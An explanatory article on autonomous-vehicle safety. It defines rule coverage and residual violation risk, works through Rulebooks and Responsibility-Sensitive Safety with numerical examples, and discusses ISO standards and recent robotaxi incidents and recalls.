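# Coverage and Residual Risk in Autonomous-Vehicle Safety

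## The two measures and the terms they rest on

An autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, is a road vehicle whose computer does all of the driving within stated limits, with no human driver standing by. It can cause harm either because the driving rules its developers wrote don't prevent some bad outcome, even when the car follows them all, or because the car breaks a rule that would have prevented the harm. Rule coverage is the share of bad outcomes, on the roads and in the conditions the developers chose, that would not happen if a vehicle always followed the rules. Residual risk is the harm to expect from the car sometimes breaking its rules.

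On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. On those facts, no traffic rule prevented the crash.

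*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by an engineer and a law professor (Koopman and Widen, 2024), describes a robotaxi that entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren, lights and horn on. A passenger was hurt. The robotaxi did not yield, although the rules of the road required it to, and yielding would have avoided the crash.

The Santa Monica crash is harder to classify than it first appears. The impact came about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next, a local outlet, argued in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been over the limit moments before. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also opened an investigation and noted that other children,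 a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby at drop-off time (NHTSA, 2026). If the developers had also written a rule that the car must pass standing cars near a school at drop-off slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out, 17 mph might have been a violation, and the same crash would then count against the car instead of the rules. Nobody can tell which kind of crash it was without a written list of rules.

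### Domain, outcome, rule, violation, implementation

Engineers design a driving system for certain roads, weather, speeds and traffic, and call these conditions its operational design domain (ODD), or domain for short. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a system that may drive only on motorways, only where pedestrians may not walk, and only up to 60 km/h. Each condition restricts one attribute of the surroundings or the operation (road type, presence of a pedestrian, speed). The domain is the set of all situations that meet every condition, and it can be infinite even when there are only three conditions.

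An undesired outcome is an event that the rules exist to prevent, and an estimate means little unless readers know which events are counted. In ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, harm means injury to people. UL 4600, a safety standard specific to autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss", which also covers damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Robotaxis can also cause trouble without crashing. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively traced an injury to any of these cases, so a tally of injury crashes would miss nearly all of them. In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA (2026) nonetheless described a driverless car that cannot deal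 safely with first responders as "a danger to the general public".

A rule is a checkable requirement on driving behaviour, and a rule set is a finite list of rules with priorities for when they conflict. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, by Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021), engineers at a Hyundai-Aptiv joint venture, gives one condition for a good rule, which is that a third party should be able to observe whether the car kept it without knowing what the car's sensors picked up. "Stop for every pedestrian on the crossing" meets this condition. "Stop for every pedestrian the cameras detect" does not, because a car with broken cameras could comply without stopping for anyone.

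A violation is an occasion on which the car's observed behaviour breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows. Blad (2026) reported in Education Week that officials in Texas documented at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some while children were getting on or off. The cars broke a clear rule, which NTSB cites by its section of the Texas Transportation Code. Violations can also vary in degree. For a rule about keeping clear of other objects, Collin and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of time steps during which the gap was too small. Some violations are the right thing to do. A car may have to cross a lane line to avoid a collision, and if the priorities put collisions first, the rule set as a whole requires it to cross. A count of violations should leave such cases out, or at least list them separately.

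The last basic term, implementation, means one particular version of the vehicle's hardware and software. Evidence about one version applies to the next only if there is an argument for why it should. Recalls show how narrowly a version can be defined. In June 2022, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, collided with a Toyota Prius during a left turn. Cruise's recall concerned a single software version that could mispredict another vehicle's path in such turns. That version was running in 80 cars at the time of the accident, and Cruise had stopped using it by the time it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022). A more recent filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), covers 105 Zoox robotaxis and software released since April 23, 2026, which in some situations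 may not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

### Rule coverage

Take the undesired outcomes that a comparison population, usually human drivers, produces in the domain over some period, and call their number N. These are the reference outcomes. Let A be the number of them that would not have happened if the vehicle under study had been in the driver's place and had always kept the rules. Rule coverage is

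C = A / N.

If human drivers have 200 injury crashes a year in some domain, and following the rules would have avoided 150 of them, C is 0.75. To count a death for more than a bruise, an analyst can weight each outcome by its severity and divide the weighted sums instead.

C is a counterfactual quantity. Most crashes have more than one participant, and whether a crash would still have happened can depend on which of them the rule-keeping vehicle replaces. In the Cruise collision, the Prius was doing 40 mph in a 25-mph zone. Replacing the Prius with a vehicle that keeps to speed limits may well prevent the crash. If the rule-keeping vehicle replaces the turning car instead, the outcome depends on what its rules require when an oncoming driver speeds.

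Other people's mistakes are also the main reason to expect C to stay below 1. On a highway with more than two lanes, a car regularly has vehicles on both sides, and a neighbour who swerves can hit it whatever it does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that forbidding the car from ever being in such a position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They want the rules to produce useful driving as well as careful driving. A figure for C is worth little without that requirement, because a rule never to move would score very well.

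An easier way to reach C = 1 is to include the rule "never be in a collision". Every crash then violates a rule by definition, so the value of C is uninformative. C is meaningful because the rules describe behaviour within the car's control, such as speed, gaps, yielding and stopping. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction in one of its examples, which has one rule for collisions where the car is at fault and a lower-ranked rule for collisions that a third party causes.

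C leaves out harms that only robotaxis cause, because N counts only what human drivers do. Koopman and Widen describe cars that stop and stay put in situations they cannot handle, to lower the risk of a crash, and so delay emergency vehicles. A rule to stop when in doubt could raise C for injury crashes while adding a problem that human drivers hardly ever cause. A complete account has to list such outcomes next to C, with their own rate.

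### Residual violation probability

The residual violation probability is the chance that a given implementation breaks a given rule. Engineers can express it per mile, or per encounter with a situation in which the rule applies. The two are related by

violations per mile = encounters per mile × probability of violation per encounter.

(Strictly, the left side is a rate and not a probability, but for rare events the two are almost the same number.)

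Suppose a software version wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it meets. In a suburb where it meets one every 500 miles, it commits two violations per million miles. In a business district where it meets one every 5,000 miles, it commits 0.2. The software is equally bad at handling buses in both places, but only the per-encounter figure shows this. Someone who wants to know how many violations a town will see next year needs the per-mile figure. A rule that is always in force, such as the speed limit, has no separate encounters to count, so counting by the mile is natural.

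The 19 Texas incidents don't give a violation probability without the number of stopped buses the cars met. If the cars had met 1,900 stopped buses in that time, the probability would be 1 percent per encounter; with 19,000 buses it would be 0.1 percent. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 that covered 3,067 vehicles, and said the fix was fully in place by November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, and its investigators stated that a majority of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. So the new version's violation probability was above zero. But the incident counts don't show whether it was higher or lower than the old version's, because almost a year of driving lay between the fix and the query, and a version that errs less often can still have more incidents if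 it meets more buses.

Residual risk is these probabilities weighted by harm. It is calculated by multiplying each rule's violation rate by the average harm per violation, then adding up the results for all the rules. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions from the school-bus incidents, but that does not make the expected harm zero, because the rule exists for the rare occasion when a child is in the road.

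### What each number belongs to

Two companies could adopt the same rule set for the same city and run it on quite different cars. C would be the same for both, because its definition assumes perfect rule-keeping and does not depend on cameras, code or maps. Their violation probabilities, however, could differ a hundredfold. Similarly, a software update can change the violation probability without changing C, unless the developers also rewrite the rules. A new rule raises C even before any car can follow it, and a rule that is difficult to follow may have a high violation probability.

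Both measures depend on the domain, and developers change it often. After a Waymo car apparently drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph in April 2026, the company tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to the Dallas Observer. In May it restricted freeway driving while it worked on improvements, according to a statement to CNBC carried by The Washington Times (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November, and that days later the company issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

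An invented example shows how such a restriction changes C. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes a year in a domain, 80 on streets and 20 on freeways, and the rules would avoid 56 of the street crashes and 18 of the freeway crashes. C is then 74/100, or 0.74. Removing freeways from the domain lowers C to 56/80, or 0.70, even though the car is no longer exposed to freeway crashes and the number of crashes the rules would not avoid drops from 26 to 24. If the rules avoided a smaller share of crashes on freeways than on streets, removing freeways would raise C instead. A figure for C therefore needs to be reported with its domain and N, and two figures are comparable only if both are the same.

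Violation probability shifts for a similar reason. If a version breaks rules more often per mile on freeways, removing freeways lowers its average even if the code is unchanged. The per-encounter figure for one rule is steadier, but it also falls if the remaining encounters are easier, such as when the vehicle meets school buses only in clear weather.

All this assumes that the car stays inside its domain. A human driver can judge that the fog has become too thick. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car must by default enforce the limit itself, and must also respond safely when conditions change at short notice. The natural way to handle this is to add a rule that the car must stay within its domain, so that driving into a flood counts as a violation and has a probability like any other.

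Under Shakeri's definition, an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. If this is right, C also depends partly on the implementation, because a car with poorer sensors will have a smaller domain. The practical solution is to fix the domain in writing before computing both numbers for it.

### Separating errors in the rules from errors in the car

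If C depends only on rules and domain, people can examine the rules before any car exists. Collin and colleagues make this point about Rulebooks, a formal method that ranks a car's possible paths by an ordered list of rules. The specification of behaviour does not depend on how the planning software works, so developers can verify it separately, and this "effectively decouples errors due to poor specification from errors due to poor implementation". They do this by using the rules to rank many possible paths in many situations, then checking whether the top-ranked paths are what a sensible person would want.

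Their own small example contains an error of this kind. It has three rules, in descending order of priority: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal without delay. A car is parked in the lane ahead, and the law forbids crossing the centre line. If the lane is wide enough, the best path under the rules is to edge past the parked car. If the lane is slightly narrower, the car can pass only by crossing the line or breaking the clearance rule, so the best path is to stop behind the parked car and stay there permanently. A car that followed the rules perfectly would do exactly that. If nobody wants this behaviour, the fault lies in the rules, and the authors suggest reducing the required clearance at low speed. If the car instead squeezed past with too small a gap, the fault would lie in the implementation, because that path ranks last under the rules, and changing the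 rules would not fix it.

The separation saves work because it tells engineers where to look, but it has limits that the same authors partly concede. They specify behaviour for a car with perfect information about its surroundings, which no car has. They also allow that a practical rule set may account for a design's weaknesses, for example by limiting the speed of a car that recognises objects poorly. Once developers do that, the rules depend on the implementation, and C has to be recomputed for each design. Crash investigators face a harder version of the problem because they often have a video but no copy of the rules. In May, NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into 16 crashes involving cars from the company Avride, some of which had changed lanes into vehicles beside them. The agency wrote that the behaviour "may also constitute traffic safety violations", but did not decide whether it did.

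### The same words in other senses

In the testing literature, coverage usually means how much of the domain the tests or data have examined, which is more clearly called scenario coverage. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) addresses coverage in this sense and test sets that contain too few night scenes or partly hidden pedestrians. Scenario coverage can be high when rule coverage is low, and vice versa. A thousand test drives past school buses don't increase rule coverage if the rule set has no rule about school buses. If it has such a rule, it covers the outcomes that following the rule would avoid, even if no test includes a school bus, but then nobody would know whether the car follows the rule.

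Residual risk also has a broader official meaning. ISO 26262 defines it as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", as quoted in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). This covers harm from every cause, so a car that never broke a rule would have no residual risk in the narrow sense but could still have plenty in the ISO sense. "Total remaining risk" is a clearer name for the ISO quantity, which includes both harm from breaking the rules and harm that can occur even when the rules are followed.

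ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. The hazards it covers come from malfunctions, which are failures or behaviour that the designers did not intend. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. In the terms used above, this means assuming that C is 1.

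### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

A companion standard, ISO 21448, does not make that assumption. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, shortcomings that can exist in a system with no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, and a performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's inadequate range in rain. Either kind may have no effect until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, causes it to produce hazardous behaviour.

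An insufficiency of specification corresponds fairly well to a shortfall in rule coverage, but a violation doesn't correspond to any single ISO category. The robotaxi that failed to yield to the fire truck may have detected the siren too late, which would be a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, or its software may have had a bug, which would be a malfunction under ISO 26262. The violation probability includes the event in either case. NHTSA's July 2026 letter used the ISO 21448 term "functional insufficiency" for the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes, but didn't specify whether the insufficiency was one of specification or performance.

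ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios along two lines, by whether they are safe for the system and by whether the developers know about them. That gives four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers work to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They start from a specification, search it for hazards, and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. When they find a problem, they improve the system or restrict its use, often by narrowing the domain. Verification then mainly covers Area 2 by testing scenarios already on the list, while validation mainly covers Area 3 through long drives and fleet tests that may reveal something nobody had thought of. Monitoring continues after release.

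Whether the residual risk is small enough depends on an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm that counts as tolerable, and the validation target is a pass-or-fail test result that would show the system meets it. Betschinske and colleagues take an example from the standard's annex, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The acceptance criterion is that needless braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions by human drivers. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the average distance between collisions. The validation target is a distance of test driving derived from that figure.

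The four areas differ from both measures because "known" and "unknown" describe what the developers know. When a tester discovers a dangerous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car, the rules and the true value of C stay the same, and only the estimates change. A dangerous scenario can also be familiar. Everyone knows about school buses, and NHTSA insisted in its letter that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" either.

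Koopman and Widen doubt one premise of the standard, that developers can write a complete enough specification before the cars go on the road. Collin and colleagues are more hopeful because a specification can consist of general rules. A list of scenarios with a prescribed response to each doesn't cover any scenario missing from the list, but a rule such as "keep clear of other objects" applies even in situations its writers never imagined. If the rules are ordered by priority, the car can still use them to rank its options in those situations. Collin and colleagues expect a car built on such rules to do better in Area 3, but they offer no measurement to support this.

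## How a finite set of rules can govern driving

Rule coverage assumes that a finite list of rules can determine what a car should do anywhere in its domain. A list that pairs every situation with the right action is enough for an airbag, which involves only one decision, but it could not cover driving because there are too many situations. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a set of simulated driving tests, counted over a million combinations of up to three other road users around a car, describing each road user only by its type, manoeuvre and position relative to the car. Each combination has endless variants in speed, distance and timing. Collin and colleagues add that the writers of such a list could miss combinations of requirements that no car can satisfy together.

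General rules don't require a list of every driving situation because they apply to paths. Each rule scores any path the car might follow by how badly the path breaks that rule. Even in a situation nobody foresaw, the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) can generate candidate paths, score each one and choose the best. The people who write the rules have to decide only how to score violations of each rule and which rules matter more.

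### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by engineers at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, sets out the method. The method's basic object is a realization, which is a full account of what happens on the road, including the movements of other road users. A rule is a function r that assigns each realization x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation.

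The choice of scale matters most when the car can't comply. If a rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has briefly exceeded the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. It can if the score is the time spent above the limit, and multiplying that time by the largest excess speed also penalises going much too fast. For collisions with people, the nuTonomy engineers suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still has reason to brake. They rule out no path as infeasible, so if every path is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

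A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. The order is what mathematicians call a preorder, so one rule can outrank another, two rules can rank equally, or a pair can be left unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable area ranks equally with respecting lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked relative to each other.

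The priorities among rules produce a ranking of realizations. Realization x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may do worse than y on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The nuTonomy engineers prove that this ranking is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. When the rules are ranked in a single order of priority, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

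Many planners instead add up weighted penalties. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that this amounts to giving all the rules equal rank. A large enough saving in time can then outweigh a slightly worse collision, whereas strict priority rules out that trade-off.

In an example from the nuTonomy paper, a car has an obstacle ahead and four possible paths. Path a ends at the obstacle. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. The top rule is not to get blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The rules on lane-keeping and clearance come between them, with neither ranked above the other. Path a therefore ranks last, and c ranks above d because it is shorter, but the rulebook does not rank b against c or d. The engineers consider this a strength because the rulebook does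 not settle questions on which its writers have no view.

Developers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference it already contains:

- They can rank two rules that were unranked. Putting lane-keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, and the opposite choice gives c, d, b, a.
- They can merge rules of equal rank into one score, for instance a weighted sum.
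- They can add a new rule below all the others.

A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own details. But the restriction on new rules makes gaps in coverage harder to close, because a rule at the bottom only separates paths that tie on every other rule. Suppose that after the Santa Monica crash developers add a rule to drive slowly past standing cars near a school, and put it below a rule to arrive without delay. The faster path always has less delay, so the new rule never slows the car. To have any effect, the rule has to go higher up, where it can reverse preferences that the developers have already checked. Closing a gap will therefore often mean checking the whole rulebook again.

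### Scoring the parked-car example

Collin and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a three-rule example in which a car waits forever behind a parked one. In descending priority, the rules are to keep clear of objects, stay in the lane and reach the goal in zero time. The last rule is deliberately impossible to keep, because a rule to arrive in the minimum time would need a different minimum for every scenario, whereas the time steps a car takes to arrive can simply be counted.

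| Path | Clearance broken? | Lane rule broken, wide lane? | Lane rule broken, narrow lane? | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the parked car | No | No | No | Never arrives |
| Drive straight past | Yes | No | No | Short |
| Move left and pass | No | No | Yes | Short |

Driving straight past breaks the top rule, so it ranks last in both lanes. In the wide lane, moving left and stopping tie on clearance and lane-keeping, and moving left ranks first because it reaches the goal sooner. In the narrow lane, moving left breaks the lane rule and stopping does not, so stopping ranks first regardless of time to the goal, without a separate rule for narrow lanes.

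Developers could prevent the permanent stop by ranking arrival time above lane-keeping, but the car would then also cut across the centre line on any bend where this saved time. Collin and colleagues suggest requiring less clearance at low speed, which has fewer side effects because the car can then drive slowly straight past without breaking any rule. They also suggest a pass mark for tests, under which a path must break neither the clearance rule nor the lane rule, but a car that stopped permanently would also pass.

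### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A rulebook ranks paths but does not guarantee that even the best one is safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, covers less ground and offers a proof. It is a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

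1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS makes a rule checkable by pairing a safety condition with a "proper response". As Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the condition uses only present positions and speeds, so a computer can check it immediately. If the car begins the proper response while the condition still holds, no collision follows.

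For the rule about the vehicle ahead, the condition is a minimum gap. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can, while the following car keeps accelerating until it responds and only then brakes. The gap that just prevents contact is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2bᵣ) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, bᵣ is the braking that the rear car commits to, and b_f is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

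Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 21²/8, or 55.1 m, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 m. The required gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 m. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22.0 m.

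This makes a large difference to traffic. If every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane would carry about 1,590 cars an hour with the gentler braking and about 2,670 with the harder braking. The other parameters matter too:

| Response time (s) | Own braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 0.83 | 4 | 8 | 50.9 |
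| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 65.4 |

*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) gives the 0.83 s as the average reaction time of driverless cars in Californian trials. If the rules set no limit on how hard the lead car can brake, the car behind must treat it as stationary. The Mobileye researchers accept that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values.

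A shorter gap is easier to keep in dense traffic, but the car must be able to brake as hard as it has committed to, including on a wet road. Raising that commitment from 4 to 6 m/s² therefore makes the distance easier to keep but the braking harder to achieve, and could raise the probability of a violation. If the lead car brakes harder than assumed, at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25. A follower that started 40.4 m behind and can't brake harder than 4 m/s² may then hit it at about 6 m/s, even though it kept the required gap throughout. Under the fifth rule, the follower must brake harder or swerve, but only if it can.

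### What the no-collision theorem assumes

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than required. The rear car may continue as before for the response time, within its acceleration limit, and must then brake at the agreed rate until the gap is safe again. If it is stopped, it must not start moving.

The proof works forward in time from a moment when the cars are a safe distance apart. The gap must become unsafe before they can collide. From that moment, the proper response either restores a safe gap or brings the rear car to a stop without contact, and the argument repeats. On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so they must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. Each car checks every other car separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit. The theorem is that no collisions occur if all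 road users comply. The Mobileye researchers extend it to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view.

The theorem does not imply that C is 1, because it assumes that everyone follows the rules, while rule coverage assumes that one vehicle follows them and other drivers behave as they did before. Even Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate all accidents. He values RSS partly for assigning liability, and mentions that Mobileye has applied it to NHTSA's list of pre-crash situations.

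A second difficulty is that each proof covers one kind of scenario, such as following in a lane, cutting in or crossing. A comprehensive set of rules would need proofs for a huge number of scenarios, which brings back the problem of an endless list. Hasuo's workaround lets a complex planner drive while a safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. This protects the car in scenarios that have a proof, but in the rest the car relies on the complex planner alone.

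Merging onto a highway is one of the gaps. Lin and colleagues find the original RSS rules "relatively rudimentary" there and write more specific ones, including a requirement to stop before the end of the merging lane if no space opens up. In their simulations, the extended planner cut merging distance by 53.0 percent and merging time by 73.5 percent. Part of their method relies on cars exchanging messages, which most cars can't do.

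### Reasonable assumptions about other people

RSS relies heavily on assumptions, for example about road users hidden from view. If drivers had to allow for a car approaching at any speed from behind every building, nobody could pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets drivers disregard "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden car travelling above some set speed. It also lets someone driving past parked cars assume that no pedestrian will dash out from between them.

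The child in Santa Monica did almost exactly that. The limits can vary by place, so a regulator could require drivers near schools to allow for a running child and therefore pass more slowly. With a looser limit, a car could obey RSS and still hit her, and the crash would count against C.

The Mobileye researchers also give an example with three vehicles on a highway. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS allows this because the car in front should be able to stop for anything ahead of it. But suppose the car in front was too close to a stationary vehicle and swerves around it at the last moment. The follower, relying on an assumption the rules permit, may then hit the stationary vehicle. The driver who broke the rules isn't in the crash, and the researchers concede that it may not be clear who is responsible for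 such an accident.

The engineering standard IEEE 2846 deals with the assumptions about other road users used in safety models. Hasuo singles it out among the standards efforts in which people have advocated RSS. Shared assumptions would make coverage figures easier to compare, because a developer who assumes that other road users are more considerate can write laxer rules and leave more crashes uncovered.

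Checking each neighbour separately also has a drawback. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. They concluded that RSS allows a car to help cause a crash between two others. If the first car brakes repeatedly, the car behind has to brake too, and a third car may run into the second, even though the first has kept a safe distance from everybody and broken no rule.

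### Turning traffic law into checkable rules

Most traffic rules come from laws written for people. Collin and colleagues observe that the official rules give numbers for only a few matters, such as braking distances, and leave much of the rest to the driver's judgement. Even the short RSS rules were difficult for Shea-Blymyer and Abbas to formalise. They set aside the rules on limited visibility and avoidable crashes as too vague, although the Mobileye paper defines both mathematically, with parameters still to be chosen.

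Traffic stops if nobody may take the right of way and nobody has to give it, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added to the right-of-way rule a duty on the group of cars to give it to someone. Their first formula for the ban on taking the right of way required every car to avoid proceeding unless all the others had yielded. A car sliding into a junction on a wet road can't avoid proceeding, so under this formula it was obliged to make everyone else yield. They replaced the formula with a simpler one, under which a car without the right of way does not proceed.

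Much of the work on formal traffic law uses temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A speed limit becomes "always, speed is below the limit", and reaching the destination becomes "eventually, the car is inside the target area". Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a path is from satisfying a formula it breaks, and these measurements give a rulebook its scores. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites earlier work that formalised interstate and intersection rules in temporal logic.

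Newer projects use language models for some of the translation. TR2MTL uses them to turn rules from the German road traffic regulations and the Vienna Convention into formulas that can include time limits, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from laws and regulations. Exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, need special treatment. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes handling them with defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception can override a general obligation.

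A formula can be precise and still fail to capture what people mean by a rule. Chang and colleagues note that earlier formalisations had not been checked against real driving behaviour. They formalised 19 rules and compared the resulting rankings with human choices between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios. They then changed the wording of some rules. Requiring only the car's centre point, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road changed the preferred path in 69 pairs and reduced agreement with people from about 81 to 79 percent.

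Another change redefined which vehicles count as in front, to the left or to the right. It altered only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. Two versions of a rulebook can therefore usually give the same preferred path but differ in which rule counts against the other path. Estimating violation probabilities rule by rule would give different numbers for the two versions.

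### When rules conflict

Chang and colleagues give two real examples of cars giving up lane position for another goal. A Waymo car swerved left and nearly entered the oncoming side when a scooter rider fell from the bike lane in front of it. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would consider avoiding a puddle as important as protecting a rider's life. Wongpiromsarn offers a harder case, a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Either obeying the limit or keeping up with traffic can raise the risk of a crash.

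An order of priority has to settle such cases in advance, and with 19 rules there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups, with collisions and other safety-critical matters at the top and passenger comfort near the bottom. Their rankings matched the human majority in 80.9 percent of comparisons, close to the typical individual annotator's rate of about 84 percent.

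Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86 percent. Some improvement was expected, since each order was chosen to fit the answers for that scenario, but one case suggests a real gap in the rules. When several pedestrians walk up close to the car, the default order favours swerving to restore the clearance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem, so a clearance rule that ignores who moved closer gives the wrong answer here.

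The nuTonomy engineers address a similar problem with a separate, higher-ranked rule for at-fault collisions. If a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle, the rule requires it to hit the object.

Priorities can also depend on circumstances. An ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. But if priorities change with circumstances, somebody has to list the circumstances, and a long enough list would bring back the problem of handling situations one by one, which general rules were meant to solve.

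### Planning before the outcome is known

Several recent planners build rule priorities into the search for a path. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) looks for the path that violates the rules least, taking them in strict order of priority. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses model predictive control, which plans a short stretch, drives the beginning of it and plans again. The "slacks" are allowances for breaking a rule, tiered by priority.

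Planning over short stretches carries its own risk. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a car can comply throughout its planning horizon and still reach a traffic sign in a position from which it can no longer avoid a violation. The rule may be reasonable, but the implementation does not look far enough ahead, and this adds to the violation probability.

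The original rulebooks rank completed outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule a measure of risk and a tolerance. A path's score under each rule is the amount by which its risk exceeds the tolerance, or zero if it doesn't.

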